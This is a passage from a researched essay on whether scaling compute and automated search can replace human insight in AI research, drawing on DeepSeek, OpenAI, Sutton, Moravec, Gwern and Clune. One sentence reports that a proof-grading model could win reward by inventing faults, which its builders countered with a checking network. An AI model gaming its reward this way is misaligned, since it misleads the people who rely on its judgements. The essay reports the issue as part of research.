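*DeepSearch* (2025) combined search and learning by putting tree search inside reinforcement learning. The resulting model averaged 62.95% on mathematics problems, slightly above the 62.02% of a model that was simply trained for longer, and it used about 330 GPU hours instead of 1,883. It had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the reduction in computing time might not carry over to large models.

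Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, found a specific reason why tree search had disappointed. The usual rule picks the branch *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* √(log *N* / *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result so far, *N* is the number of searches through the current position, and *n*(*a*) is the number that went down this branch. The second term encourages the search to try neglected branches. Different chess moves are distinct options, but a model writing text can phrase the same idea in ten ways. Each phrasing gets its own count, so the search keeps treating a familiar idea as new. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified problem, that if every inferior idea comes in *m* equivalent versions, sharing counts among them makes exploration *m* times more efficient in the long run.

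They replaced the count with an estimate of how familiar the idea is, which a small added network computes from the language model's internal state. Across five sets of math problems, this raised average accuracy over standard tree search by 5.0 percentage points for one model and 4.4 for another. This case is awkward for the test because reinforcement learning researchers had estimated such counts for years, and others had tried merging similar branches of text, but most people working on tree search for language models had treated the visit count as bookkeeping and so did not vary it.

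DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) say that rewarding final answers has "fundamental limitations", because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number. They trained one network to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, starting from experts' grades. This grader could get full reward for a correct grade even if it invented faults in the proof, so they trained a second network to check its criticisms. They trained a third to write proofs that the grader would accept.

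For the hardest problems, they added a large search. It began with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

So within a year the company that had dropped learned judges and explicit search was using forms of both, because it wanted good proofs instead of correct answers. The original choice wasn't necessarily a mistake. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that models judging only the final answer still dominate in practice. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) also describes wide use of tree search to improve answers and generate training data.

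*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) adds that tree search usually relies on a trained process reward model when researchers seek large gains from it. DeepSeek's two failures may therefore have been parts of one method that work better together. This makes selection harder, since even ten optional components give 1,024 combinations.

### The bet on next-token prediction

Scaling up next-token prediction was a much larger bet, and for some time the evidence seemed to be against it. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained an LSTM network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A simple classifier using the network's internal state scored 91.8% on a standard test of whether a film review is favourable, against a previous best of 90.2%. One unit tracked the sentiment of the text, although nobody had trained the network to do so.

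OpenAI then moved to the Transformer. Its first GPT model, in June 2018, beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve language tasks after some extra training on each. Four months later Google introduced BERT, which learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. A BERT model of about the same size averaged 79.6 on a standard set of language tasks, against GPT's 75.1. In 2019 another Google team systematically compared training objectives and network layouts for its T5 model and also found that filling gaps worked better than predicting the next word.

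OpenAI continued anyway, on the evidence that loss fell smoothly as models grew and that GPT-2 could attempt tasks without being trained on them, although its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and did no better than chance on one test of word meaning. OpenAI's researchers suggested that a model of the same size that could process text in both directions might be a promising next step.

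OpenAI had other general methods that improved with compute. In April 2019, its self-play system beat the world champions at Dota 2, a complex team video game. Anyone choosing the method that most resembled Sutton's examples would have invested in self-play.

Predicting text was an old idea. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English sentences. The method was already on the list, so this looks like selection again. But the comparisons that favoured BERT and T5 measured performance after further training on each task, while OpenAI increasingly wanted one model that could do a new task from instructions or a few examples.

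This change of aim affects which method works best. In 2022 Thomas Wang and colleagues compared the main options at the same scale. Next-token prediction was best when models got no further training, while a model trained to fill gaps in text was best after further training on a mixture of tasks. The conceptual discovery was mostly the choice of goal, since more compute for the old comparison would only have measured performance on the old goal more precisely.

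A rich enough company might have found the most useful method by scaling every candidate and comparing the results. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so five such runs would have been expensive in 2020 but conceivable. Somebody would still have had to try giving the models instructions instead of training them on each task.

### Hardware and temporary structure

The chips people can buy also affect which methods seem to scale. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" says an idea wins this lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but these were not widely used until people began running them on graphics processors, which had been designed for video games and happened to be good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor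 cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. The next year another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

Hooker's point weakens the lesson even as a way to filter methods. Sutton treats compute as something any general method can use, but a graphics processor does some calculations far faster than others. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, so much of the chip sits idle, whereas a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. A method that needs irregular calculations may appear to level off only because nobody makes a chip for it. Hooker mentions capsule networks, a design for recognising objects and their parts, whose basic operations ran poorly on existing chips. Developing a new chip takes several years and tens of millions of dollars, and few companies will spend that on an unproven method.

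In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, advised researchers to add whatever structure the current level of compute and data requires, then remove it later, because it will eventually limit the method. He thought researchers enjoy adding structure but seldom remove it. One of his examples was the original Transformer, which had separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. That suited translation, where the input and output are in different languages. GPT models use one network for both, which makes more sense in a long conversation, where each answer becomes part of the next input.

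Chung's advice fits the record better than a rule against built-in knowledge would. Researchers had good results with convolution in vision and with guaranteed rotational symmetry in AlphaFold before they removed either. But researchers can't tell from the advice which structure they need now or when to remove it. When DeepSeek removed training on human solutions to make R1-Zero, the model's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek put some of that training back.

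### Sutton's own candidate

Someone who accepts the lesson completely still has many design choices to make, as Sutton's OaK design, presented in 2025, shows. An OaK agent first constructs features, aspects of its experience that might be worth noticing, such as a bright light or the feel of a door handle. It sets itself the problem of bringing about each of the most useful features, learns a way to do so (an "option"), learns to predict what each option leads to, and plans with those predictions. As it learns, the agent also adjusts a separate learning rate for each number in its network.

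Several of these steps don't work reliably yet. Sutton lists continual learning and the construction of good new features as unsolved problems. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty of continual learning by training ordinary deep networks on one image-recognition task after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units.

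That remedy fits the lesson because it is simple, contains no knowledge about images and gains from a longer training run. But the lesson alone wasn't enough to identify it. Researchers had to notice a failure that doesn't appear when a network trains once on a fixed dataset, and measure something most of the field wasn't measuring. Sutton's preference for OaK over language models likewise comes from his views about goals and experience, which some people who accept the lesson reject.

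### Who chooses the search?

A search could choose which method to scale, but it would need a set of candidates, an evaluator and a rule for deciding what to try next, and each of these can be good or bad. A second search could choose the first, but it would need its own candidates, evaluator and rule, and so on without end. At some level, something other than a search has to make the choice. If that something is always human insight, the claim that automated researchers need only scale and search is false.

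In practice, limited compute ends the regress quickly. Suppose a useful trial of one method takes 10²⁰ FLOP. Searching through a thousand methods then takes 10²³, and comparing a thousand ways of searching takes 10²⁶, about a fifth of the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2025 data. One level higher would take 10²⁹. So people settle the higher levels by judgement or habit, because they don't have the compute to search them.

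Evolution is the best reply to the regress argument. Nobody chose natural selection as a search method. It began once molecules could copy themselves with occasional errors and some copies lasted or multiplied better than others. It later changed its own search, for example through sexual reproduction, and it produced brains, which are themselves a general learning method. Universal search supports the same point in theory. The regress also applies to people, since nobody chose how a scientist's mind comes up with ideas. If people can have ideas without an infinite series of choosers, perhaps machines can too.

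This reply refutes the claim that insight is logically necessary, but not the claim that insight can reduce the computation needed. Every search starts from something the search itself did not produce, and a poor starting point can make the computation required impractical. Evolution started from almost nothing and took an enormous amount of computation. A company that starts from Transformers, GRPO and a library of published papers needs far less because it builds on people's earlier discoveries.

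A more modest reply is that automated researchers don't need to make conceptual discoveries if people have already made enough. The research literature contains thousands of methods, most of which nobody has tested at scale. R1 supports this view, because the method that worked was already known and DeepSeek had to recognise it. The success of next-token prediction supports it only partly, because the old method became useful after people changed the goal. Whether the literature already contains enough methods is an empirical question, and one current dispute may help answer it.

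### The dispute over sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a system can learn from a given amount of data. Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, 50,000 to a million times as many. He thinks recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, much of it from paid experts, and he finds it unclear whether models have become much better at learning.

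One might hope that larger models will close the gap, because they learn more from each token. Patel argues that they can't, using the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. It gives the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of data as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

with α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. When a company divides its compute optimally, the model-size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no model-size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss was as high as before. That reduces the data needed by a factor of

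(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

or roughly ten, as Patel says. Against a gap of at least 50,000, this is very little. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

Sutskever reached a similar view by another route. He had helped to make the bet on next-token prediction, and later founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives his rough dates: research from 2012 to 2020, scaling from 2020 to 2025, and research again from 2026. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. As Calcalist quotes him, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."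 He also complained that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. He has a financial interest in this view, because his company depends on investors believing that ideas matter more than size, but holding it also meant giving up much of his own earlier strategy.

Others doubt that such a gap exists. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to the familiar claim that a teenager learns to drive in thirty hours, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the physical world. Driving lessons are more like the short final stage of a model's training. On this view, the comparison gives no reason to think that deep learning lacks some major algorithm. Patel replies that even counting those years, self-driving companies have used a thousand to ten thousand times more data than the teenager.

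In an experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018), people solved a simple video game in about two minutes. They took more than twenty when the researchers redrew it so that ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked familiar. This suggests that prior knowledge accounts for a good part of human speed, but it doesn't show where that knowledge came from. Evolution can't have supplied most of it directly, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte and the largest models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for a brain that then learns during life.

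A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site makes the different objection that next-token loss is an unfair measure, since people predict text far worse than models do, and that models can learn a language from material in their prompt. In 2024, for example, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, translated into it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The comparison is fair for that final stage of learning, but the model first needed an enormous amount of training.

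Patel's calculation also extends a formula well beyond the experiments behind it, which used models that saw most of their text only once. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes nearly the opposite approach, training extremely large networks at very high learning rates on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. He thinks this might produce human-like generalisation. If it worked, the method would be a selection from known parts, though one that few laboratories were trying.

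People also disagree about whether the lesson favours working on the problem at all. One Dwarkesh Podcast reader, who works on open AI research, says that an obsession with human intelligence contradicts the bitter lesson and that companies should build on their models' existing strengths. Patel agrees that it makes sense for companies to keep scaling what works, but he thinks the differences between their models and people indicate what the companies will have to solve later. Both positions are consistent with Sutton's essay, in which he warns against copying human thinking but wants agents that discover as people do.

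According to Patel, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Another reader calls this circular, because systems that learn inefficiently would have to discover how to learn efficiently. A third replies that it would be "just an expensive search", which is the better argument, since evolution produced efficient learners without anyone understanding learning. Whether there is enough compute for the search depends on how it scores candidates. A search that scores them by their loss after ten trillion tokens may reject a method that would have been far ahead after 200 million.

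Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited people to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter. The first year's winner was a variant of BERT that learned by filling in missing words, a method that next-token prediction had outperformed at large scale.

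## Does more compute make the right method easier to find?

More compute makes a good general method easier to recognise, because the most valuable methods have their largest advantage in large training runs. It helps less with inventing the method. Large runs are also expensive, so researchers compare most ideas in small ones, where a method that is worse at large scale sometimes performs better.

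### Software follows hardware

The view that insight is easy to come by once compute is plentiful is older than Sutton's essay. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as its researchers' computers do. Computers as a whole became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers were short of money, and their programs still ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) in 1990. After that, the power available to them doubled every year. By 1998 it had reached 500 MIPS, and programs could read printed text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

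Moravec thought that faster machines also changed which methods people used. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs for reading text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. He thought good ideas still mattered, but he expected people to find them by trying enough things. Computer chess, he wrote, took "a handful of good ideas, culled by trial and error", as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

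This was not the usual view when Moravec started. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs or, as he joked, two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether Moravec would therefore fire most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and an ordinary computer each cost $100,000 a year, the computer starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would reach the goal in year 20, because twenty doublings multiply the power by about a million. If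 seven-eighths of them were fired and the savings spent on hardware, the machines would be ready in year 17, or in year 14 if only ten researchers were left. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

Hanson replied that the model still needed three numbers: how many trials success takes, what each trial costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He also objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields seemed limited by computing speed, so progress in them might reveal little about problems limited by knowledge. Language models have since acquired a great deal of knowledge through massive computation, so Moravec's position on this point looks better than it did in 1998. But his evidence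 mostly shows that old ideas started to work when the hardware arrived, which doesn't establish that the hardware made new ideas easier to think of.

### What trial and error explains

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, credits Moravec with seeing much of this in advance. Gwern had once dismissed the idea that bigger computers would lead to intelligence, because nobody had a general algorithm that could use them. By 2020 he had changed his mind: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come." He thinks recurrent networks such as LSTMs would probably have worked too, and that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency.

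Even if he is right, efficiency on this scale matters. Gwern puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. If an LSTM had needed 350 times as much compute, roughly the gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for the early Transformer, the same result would have cost about $1.75 billion, more than the $1 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before.

In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, Gwern says that people discovered the Transformer by "a huge amount of trial-and-error". He thinks the real history would not help anyone understand the design, so he offers an imaginary one. It begins with counting which words follow which, then represents words as lists of numbers, so that a model can apply what it learns about "king" to "queen". A neural network then predicts the next word from the last few, and later the same network slides along the whole text. Next, every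 word influences every other word through fixed weights. Finally, the words determine those weights, which is self-attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer.

Gwern calls this last move the trickiest and says it isn't obvious. He would happily leave other parts of the design, such as the choice of normalisation (how the network rescales its signals), to an automated search. For most of the Transformer, then, his account supports the claim that more compute makes the right method easier to find, but it doesn't for the main idea, self-attention. Trial and error also describes only how people tested their ideas, and somebody had to think of self-attention before anyone could try it.

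### Why large gains are hard to miss

Forethought gives a better reason to think that compute can replace insight. If nobody had invented the Transformer and somebody built a very bad one in 2026, it might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but anyone could see that it was better. At a smaller scale, bad settings could easily hide the gain, especially against an older method that people had spent years tuning. As compute grows, researchers therefore need less taste to notice a good scale-dependent method. Forethought also suggests that each new level of compute makes new methods worth using.

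GPT-3 shows that a large training run can succeed despite using compute inefficiently. OpenAI trained the model, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. It was a breakthrough even though, according to the Chinchilla formula, a smaller model trained on more text would have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured a similar effect. They trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). The share of settings that came close to the best result was 7.9% for a model with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for one with 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding a good setting, a researcher choosing at random would need about 36 tries for the small model and about nine for the larger one.

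However, if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, a run with 33 times as many parameters takes about 1,100 times as much compute. Nine tries on the larger model then take about 280 times as much compute as 36 on the small one. Bigger experiments are more forgiving, but finding things out with them takes more compute.

Forethought's argument also applies only after somebody has tried the new method. If nobody has thought to try self-attention, training a larger LSTM won't reveal it. More compute can allow more trials, which makes it more likely that somebody will try the right method, but researchers have to choose between more trials and larger ones. With 10²⁶ FLOP, they can test a million methods at 10²⁰ FLOP each or a hundred at 10²⁴. If their total compute grows tenfold and they make every test ten times larger, they try no more methods than before.

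### When small tests favour the wrong method

A simple example shows how a small test can mislead. Let *C* be compute in units of 10¹⁶ FLOP, and suppose that the reducible loss is

*C*^(−0.05) for method A and 1.2 *C*^(−0.07) for method B.

A and B are equal when *C*^0.02 = 1.2, so *C* = 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. A is better below that amount of compute, and B is better above it.

| Compute used by A (FLOP) | Compute B needs to match it |
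|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 13.5 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.6 times as much |
| 10²⁰ | about the same |
| 10²² | 3.8 times less |
| 10²⁴ | 14 times less |
| 10²⁶ | 53 times less |

A laboratory that compared the methods at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject B, and in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP it would then use 53 times as much compute as B needs for the same result. If a poor first implementation of B wastes nine-tenths of its compute, B won't overtake A until about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Forethought is right that enough compute makes up for poor work, but here making up for a tenfold waste takes about 3,000 times as much compute.

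The laboratory could do better by testing both methods at two sizes. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, B's loss falls from 20% above A's to 9% above it, which suggests that B will eventually overtake A. But if poor tuning raised B's measured loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP by just under 5%, the predicted point of overtaking would move from 10²⁰ FLOP to nearly 10²⁴.

Even a small experiment would have shown the Transformer ahead of the LSTM, though by much less than at larger scales. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the two methods cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can do in less than a second. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that other methods could make small models worse and large ones better. Something similar happened with the vision transformer, which beat convolution only when it had enough training images. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles also found that neural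 networks translated much worse than the older phrase-based method when trained on little text, but better when trained on a lot.

### Scaling rules, filters and optimisers

The best-known mistake of this kind is the Kaplan rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule as written out by Gundlach and colleagues gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which is why it saves so much compute at that scale. But the two rules agree at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so near that scale the mistake wasted almost no compute and was hard to see.

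Larger experiments exposed the error, but later researchers traced it partly to two choices that distort small runs more than large ones. Kaplan and colleagues left the table that converts tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts, although it makes up a large part of a small model. They also used the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate starts low and rises, for runs of every length. More careful small experiments might therefore have avoided much of the mistake.

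Most text on the web is poor, so developers normally filter out the worst of it before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested five filters on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered text gave better results than any of the five filters.

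Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" are connected. A small model seems to lack the capacity to use such text without harming the rest of what it learns. The researchers don't expect false text to help in the same way, but they found little of it in the parts of the archive they checked.

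Companies still have reason to filter for now. A filtered sample is small, so a long training run has to repeat it many times, and unfiltered text works better only once that repetition becomes a handicap. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the archive's full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on text from one common filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2025 data. They extrapolated this estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

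Still, the researchers discovered the reversal with far less than 10³⁰ FLOP. They shrank the supply of text along with the models, which reproduced on a small scale a shortage that large companies may face in the future. They would have seen no reversal if they had tested the same filters with plenty of text. A good idea about what to hold constant saved them an enormous amount of compute.

The advantage of a better optimiser, the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters, can shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared eleven optimisers. The best alternatives to AdamW, the usual choice, saved less compute in larger models, and at 1.2 billion parameters the gain was only 1.1-fold. Many of the larger gains reported in earlier papers came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. The study stopped at that size,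 so it can't show whether the advantage disappears in the largest models.

Rankings can change over a much smaller range. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how often to repeat a limited supply of text. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24 for a model of 35 million parameters, but 24 worked better for one of 80 million. More runs of the smaller model would have measured its best repetition count more precisely without showing how that count changes with model size.

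### Better small tests

Small tests can still be useful, because many of these failures come from doing the tests badly. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 settings for each model size, they could not recover a reliable relation between size and loss. The relation became clear with 64 settings and accurate with 256, even though their smallest models trained in under an hour on one chip.

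They then tested whether a Transformer should normalise its signals before or after each layer's calculation, a question researchers had worked on for years. Their small experiments favoured normalising before, as modern models do, and the advantage grew with model size. But they knew which answer to expect, and they caution that small errors build up in predictions of a much larger model's loss.

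Other teams have improved small tests in ways that need less compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to check whether small models rank mixtures of training data in the same order as large ones. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs raised the correlation above 0.92.

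Reasoning is harder to test this way because small models often can't do it at all, and comparing two methods is pointless if both score zero. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how well a small model predicts reasoning written out by a leading model. Using this measure to choose between training datasets gave the right answer 80.8% of the time, judged by the results of 1.2-billion-parameter models, and reduced the compute needed to rank the datasets at least a hundredfold.

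*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small tests alone can't show whether their results will carry over to larger models, so somebody has to train larger models to check. The paper also mentions developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But they were predicting a larger version of a method they already used, and a new method has no such track record.

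### Research taste as a multiplier

Research taste matters because laboratories can run only a small fraction of the experiments they might try. Suppose a laboratory has compute *C* for experiments, each one takes *c*, and a fraction *q* of them produce something useful. The number of useful results is then

*q* × *C*/*c*

Better taste raises *q*, the share of ideas that work, and doubling *q* helps as much as doubling the compute. A well-designed test has the same effect by lowering *c*, the compute each test needs. On this view the extended argument is partly right, since enough compute can make up for poor taste. But a researcher whose ideas work ten times as often is worth as much as ten times the compute, so taste doesn't become less valuable as laboratories grow.

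People acquire taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out, so compute also helps to produce it. Taste fades too, partly because people forget and partly because the field moves on to models that behave differently. If a team runs *E* experiments a year, gains taste *T* at a rate *sE*, and loses a fraction δ of it each year, its taste settles at

*T* = *sE*/δ

If the share of useful experiments is proportional to taste, the number of useful results is proportional to *T* × *E*, or *sE*²/δ. Doubling the number of experiments would eventually quadruple the results. This overstates the gain, because *q* can't rise above 1 and researchers usually learn less from the thousandth experiment than from the tenth. But the calculation suggests that much of what people call insight comes from earlier experiments, and that a team cut off from large experiments would gradually lose its judgement about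 large models.

Experience at the wrong scale can also produce bad taste. In the earlier example, researchers who had only trained models below 10²⁰ FLOP would have learned to prefer method A, which was the right choice for their models. The widespread belief that filtering always helps may be a real case of this.

Thinking longer can replace some experiments, but with diminishing returns. In the simplest case, a researcher thinks of *n* possible experiments and runs the most promising one. If the experiments' value follows a bell curve and the researcher judges them perfectly, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before, and nobody's judgement is perfect. Real researchers can do better by building on their earlier ideas,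 but they still need results to learn which kinds of idea work.

### When trial and error is enough

Whether a laboratory can rely on trial and error depends on two numbers that Hanson doesn't give, the compute each trial takes (*c*) and the chance that a trial hits on a good method (*q*). Finding a good method takes about *c*/*q* FLOP, and *c* must be large enough for the method's advantage to show. Suppose a laboratory has 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments and each trial has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the advantage shows at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the search takes 10²¹, or 0.001% of the laboratory's compute. The placement of normalisation layers is a question of this sort, and good taste makes little difference to it. If the advantage shows only at 10²⁴ FLOP, the search takes 10²⁷, ten times what the laboratory has. Somebody must then either pick candidates that are at least ten times as likely to work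 or invent a test that takes less compute.

Plentiful compute did not make GPT-3's approach an obvious choice for Google and DeepMind. GPT-3 was a large experiment that few organisations would run without a reason to expect success. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas already existed and that, once researchers had the data and compute, the missing piece was "conviction". Gwern observes that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to do the same. Yet by his count, five months after OpenAI published its results, nobody else had trained a comparable model even a tenth the size of GPT-3.

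OpenAI's conviction rested largely on the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to smaller models, not on a deep theory. Those laws were wrong about how to divide the compute, but they correctly predicted that loss would keep falling, which was enough to justify the bet. This is the most favourable case for the extended argument, since an automated researcher could also fit a trend to small experiments and follow it. That approach works only when the small models already show some progress on the right measure. If a method looks worse until the last few orders of magnitude of compute, there is no such trend to follow, and someone would need another reason to pay for the large run.

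As compute budgets grow, experiments that were once risky bets do become routine. Training GPT-3 took less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest run in Epoch's 2025 data, so a leading company could now try many rival methods at GPT-3's scale without being confident in any of them. It could not do this at the scale of its own largest models, where a single trial might use most of a year's compute.

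## Have automated searches discovered general methods?

Automated searches have found general methods good enough for other people to use, but nearly all of them modify something the designers supplied. DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule that Google DeepMind published in 2025, comes closest to an exception. Its designers specified only some of what an agent should learn to predict, and an automated process determined the rest.

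### Clune's plan

The fullest plan for automating the discovery of methods appeared in May 2019, two months after Sutton's essay. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that would learn the parts of an intelligent machine and how to combine them. It would search for network architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which agents train. Clune contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the parts one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually put them together. He lists more than fifty possible parts, from convolution to theory of mind, and suspects that others are still missing. Combining them by hand would be very hard, because a part that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest.

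Clune argues partly from history. Learned features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision, and he expects the same to happen to the tools of machine learning. He also points out that evolution has already produced general intelligence from a very simple algorithm, so the AI-GA approach is the only one he is certain can work, given enough computation. He cites Sutton to support using a method that can absorb whatever compute becomes available. He thought an AI-GA would probably produce general AI before the manual approach did, but he was very unsure, and he expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term.

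The plan still leaves a good deal to people, who must choose what Clune calls the "materials" of the networks, such as connections that can change while an agent is acting, and decide how to describe an architecture so that a program can vary it. Clune says a program could search for the materials too, but that leads back to the regress of searches that choose searches.

The hardest part is deciding how to score the environments. One could reward those that make agents more intelligent, but Clune thinks this would fail even if people could agree on how to measure intelligence. Selecting bacteria by their IQ test scores would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero. A score can also lead a search in the wrong direction. Before the microwave oven was invented, someone who wanted to cook food much faster would have done better to fund radar research than to reward devices that heated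 food slightly faster. This is a serious problem for the claim that automated researchers need only scale and search, and Clune raises it even though he is sympathetic to the general idea.

Clune's own group had built POET, a system that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current agents. This avoids scoring intelligence directly. But people chose the kinds of obstacle, so POET cannot generate other kinds of problem, such as chess problems.

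### Searching for networks and optimisers

Clune's best evidence came from neural architecture search. People define a set of possible network designs, and a program trains some of them and uses their scores to propose others. In an early example, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used 800 graphics processors to train 12,800 candidate networks on small images. Clune notes that by 2019 an automated search had designed the network with the best result on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition.

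The same year, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much of this success came from the search procedure by picking designs at random from the same sets of options. When random search stopped training weak candidates early, it did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on both an image task and a text task. A version in which all candidates shared one set of trained weights gave the best result of any architecture search on the text task.

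This makes sense if people had already removed most of the bad options. Suppose one design in a hundred is nearly as good as the best. Then 300 random tries will find such a design with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

so a cleverer procedure can't add much. The options for image networks were mostly kinds of convolution and pooling (which summarises neighbouring values). When the vision transformer arrived in 2020, it came from people who had used a design outside those sets, and no number of trials within them would have produced it.

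AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, gave the search far more freedom. It started from empty programs and built them up from basic mathematical operations, which excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The researchers specified only that each program should have one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from an example. They scored the programs on small classification tasks. Using random changes and selection, the search eventually found a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each connection contributes to an error. On small images, it then found several other techniques that researchers already used.

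So a search can reach an important idea that nobody put on its list. But Google's researchers reported that good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion in this space. AutoML-Zero found only ideas that people had known for years, and it found them on tiny tasks where each trial took very little computation.

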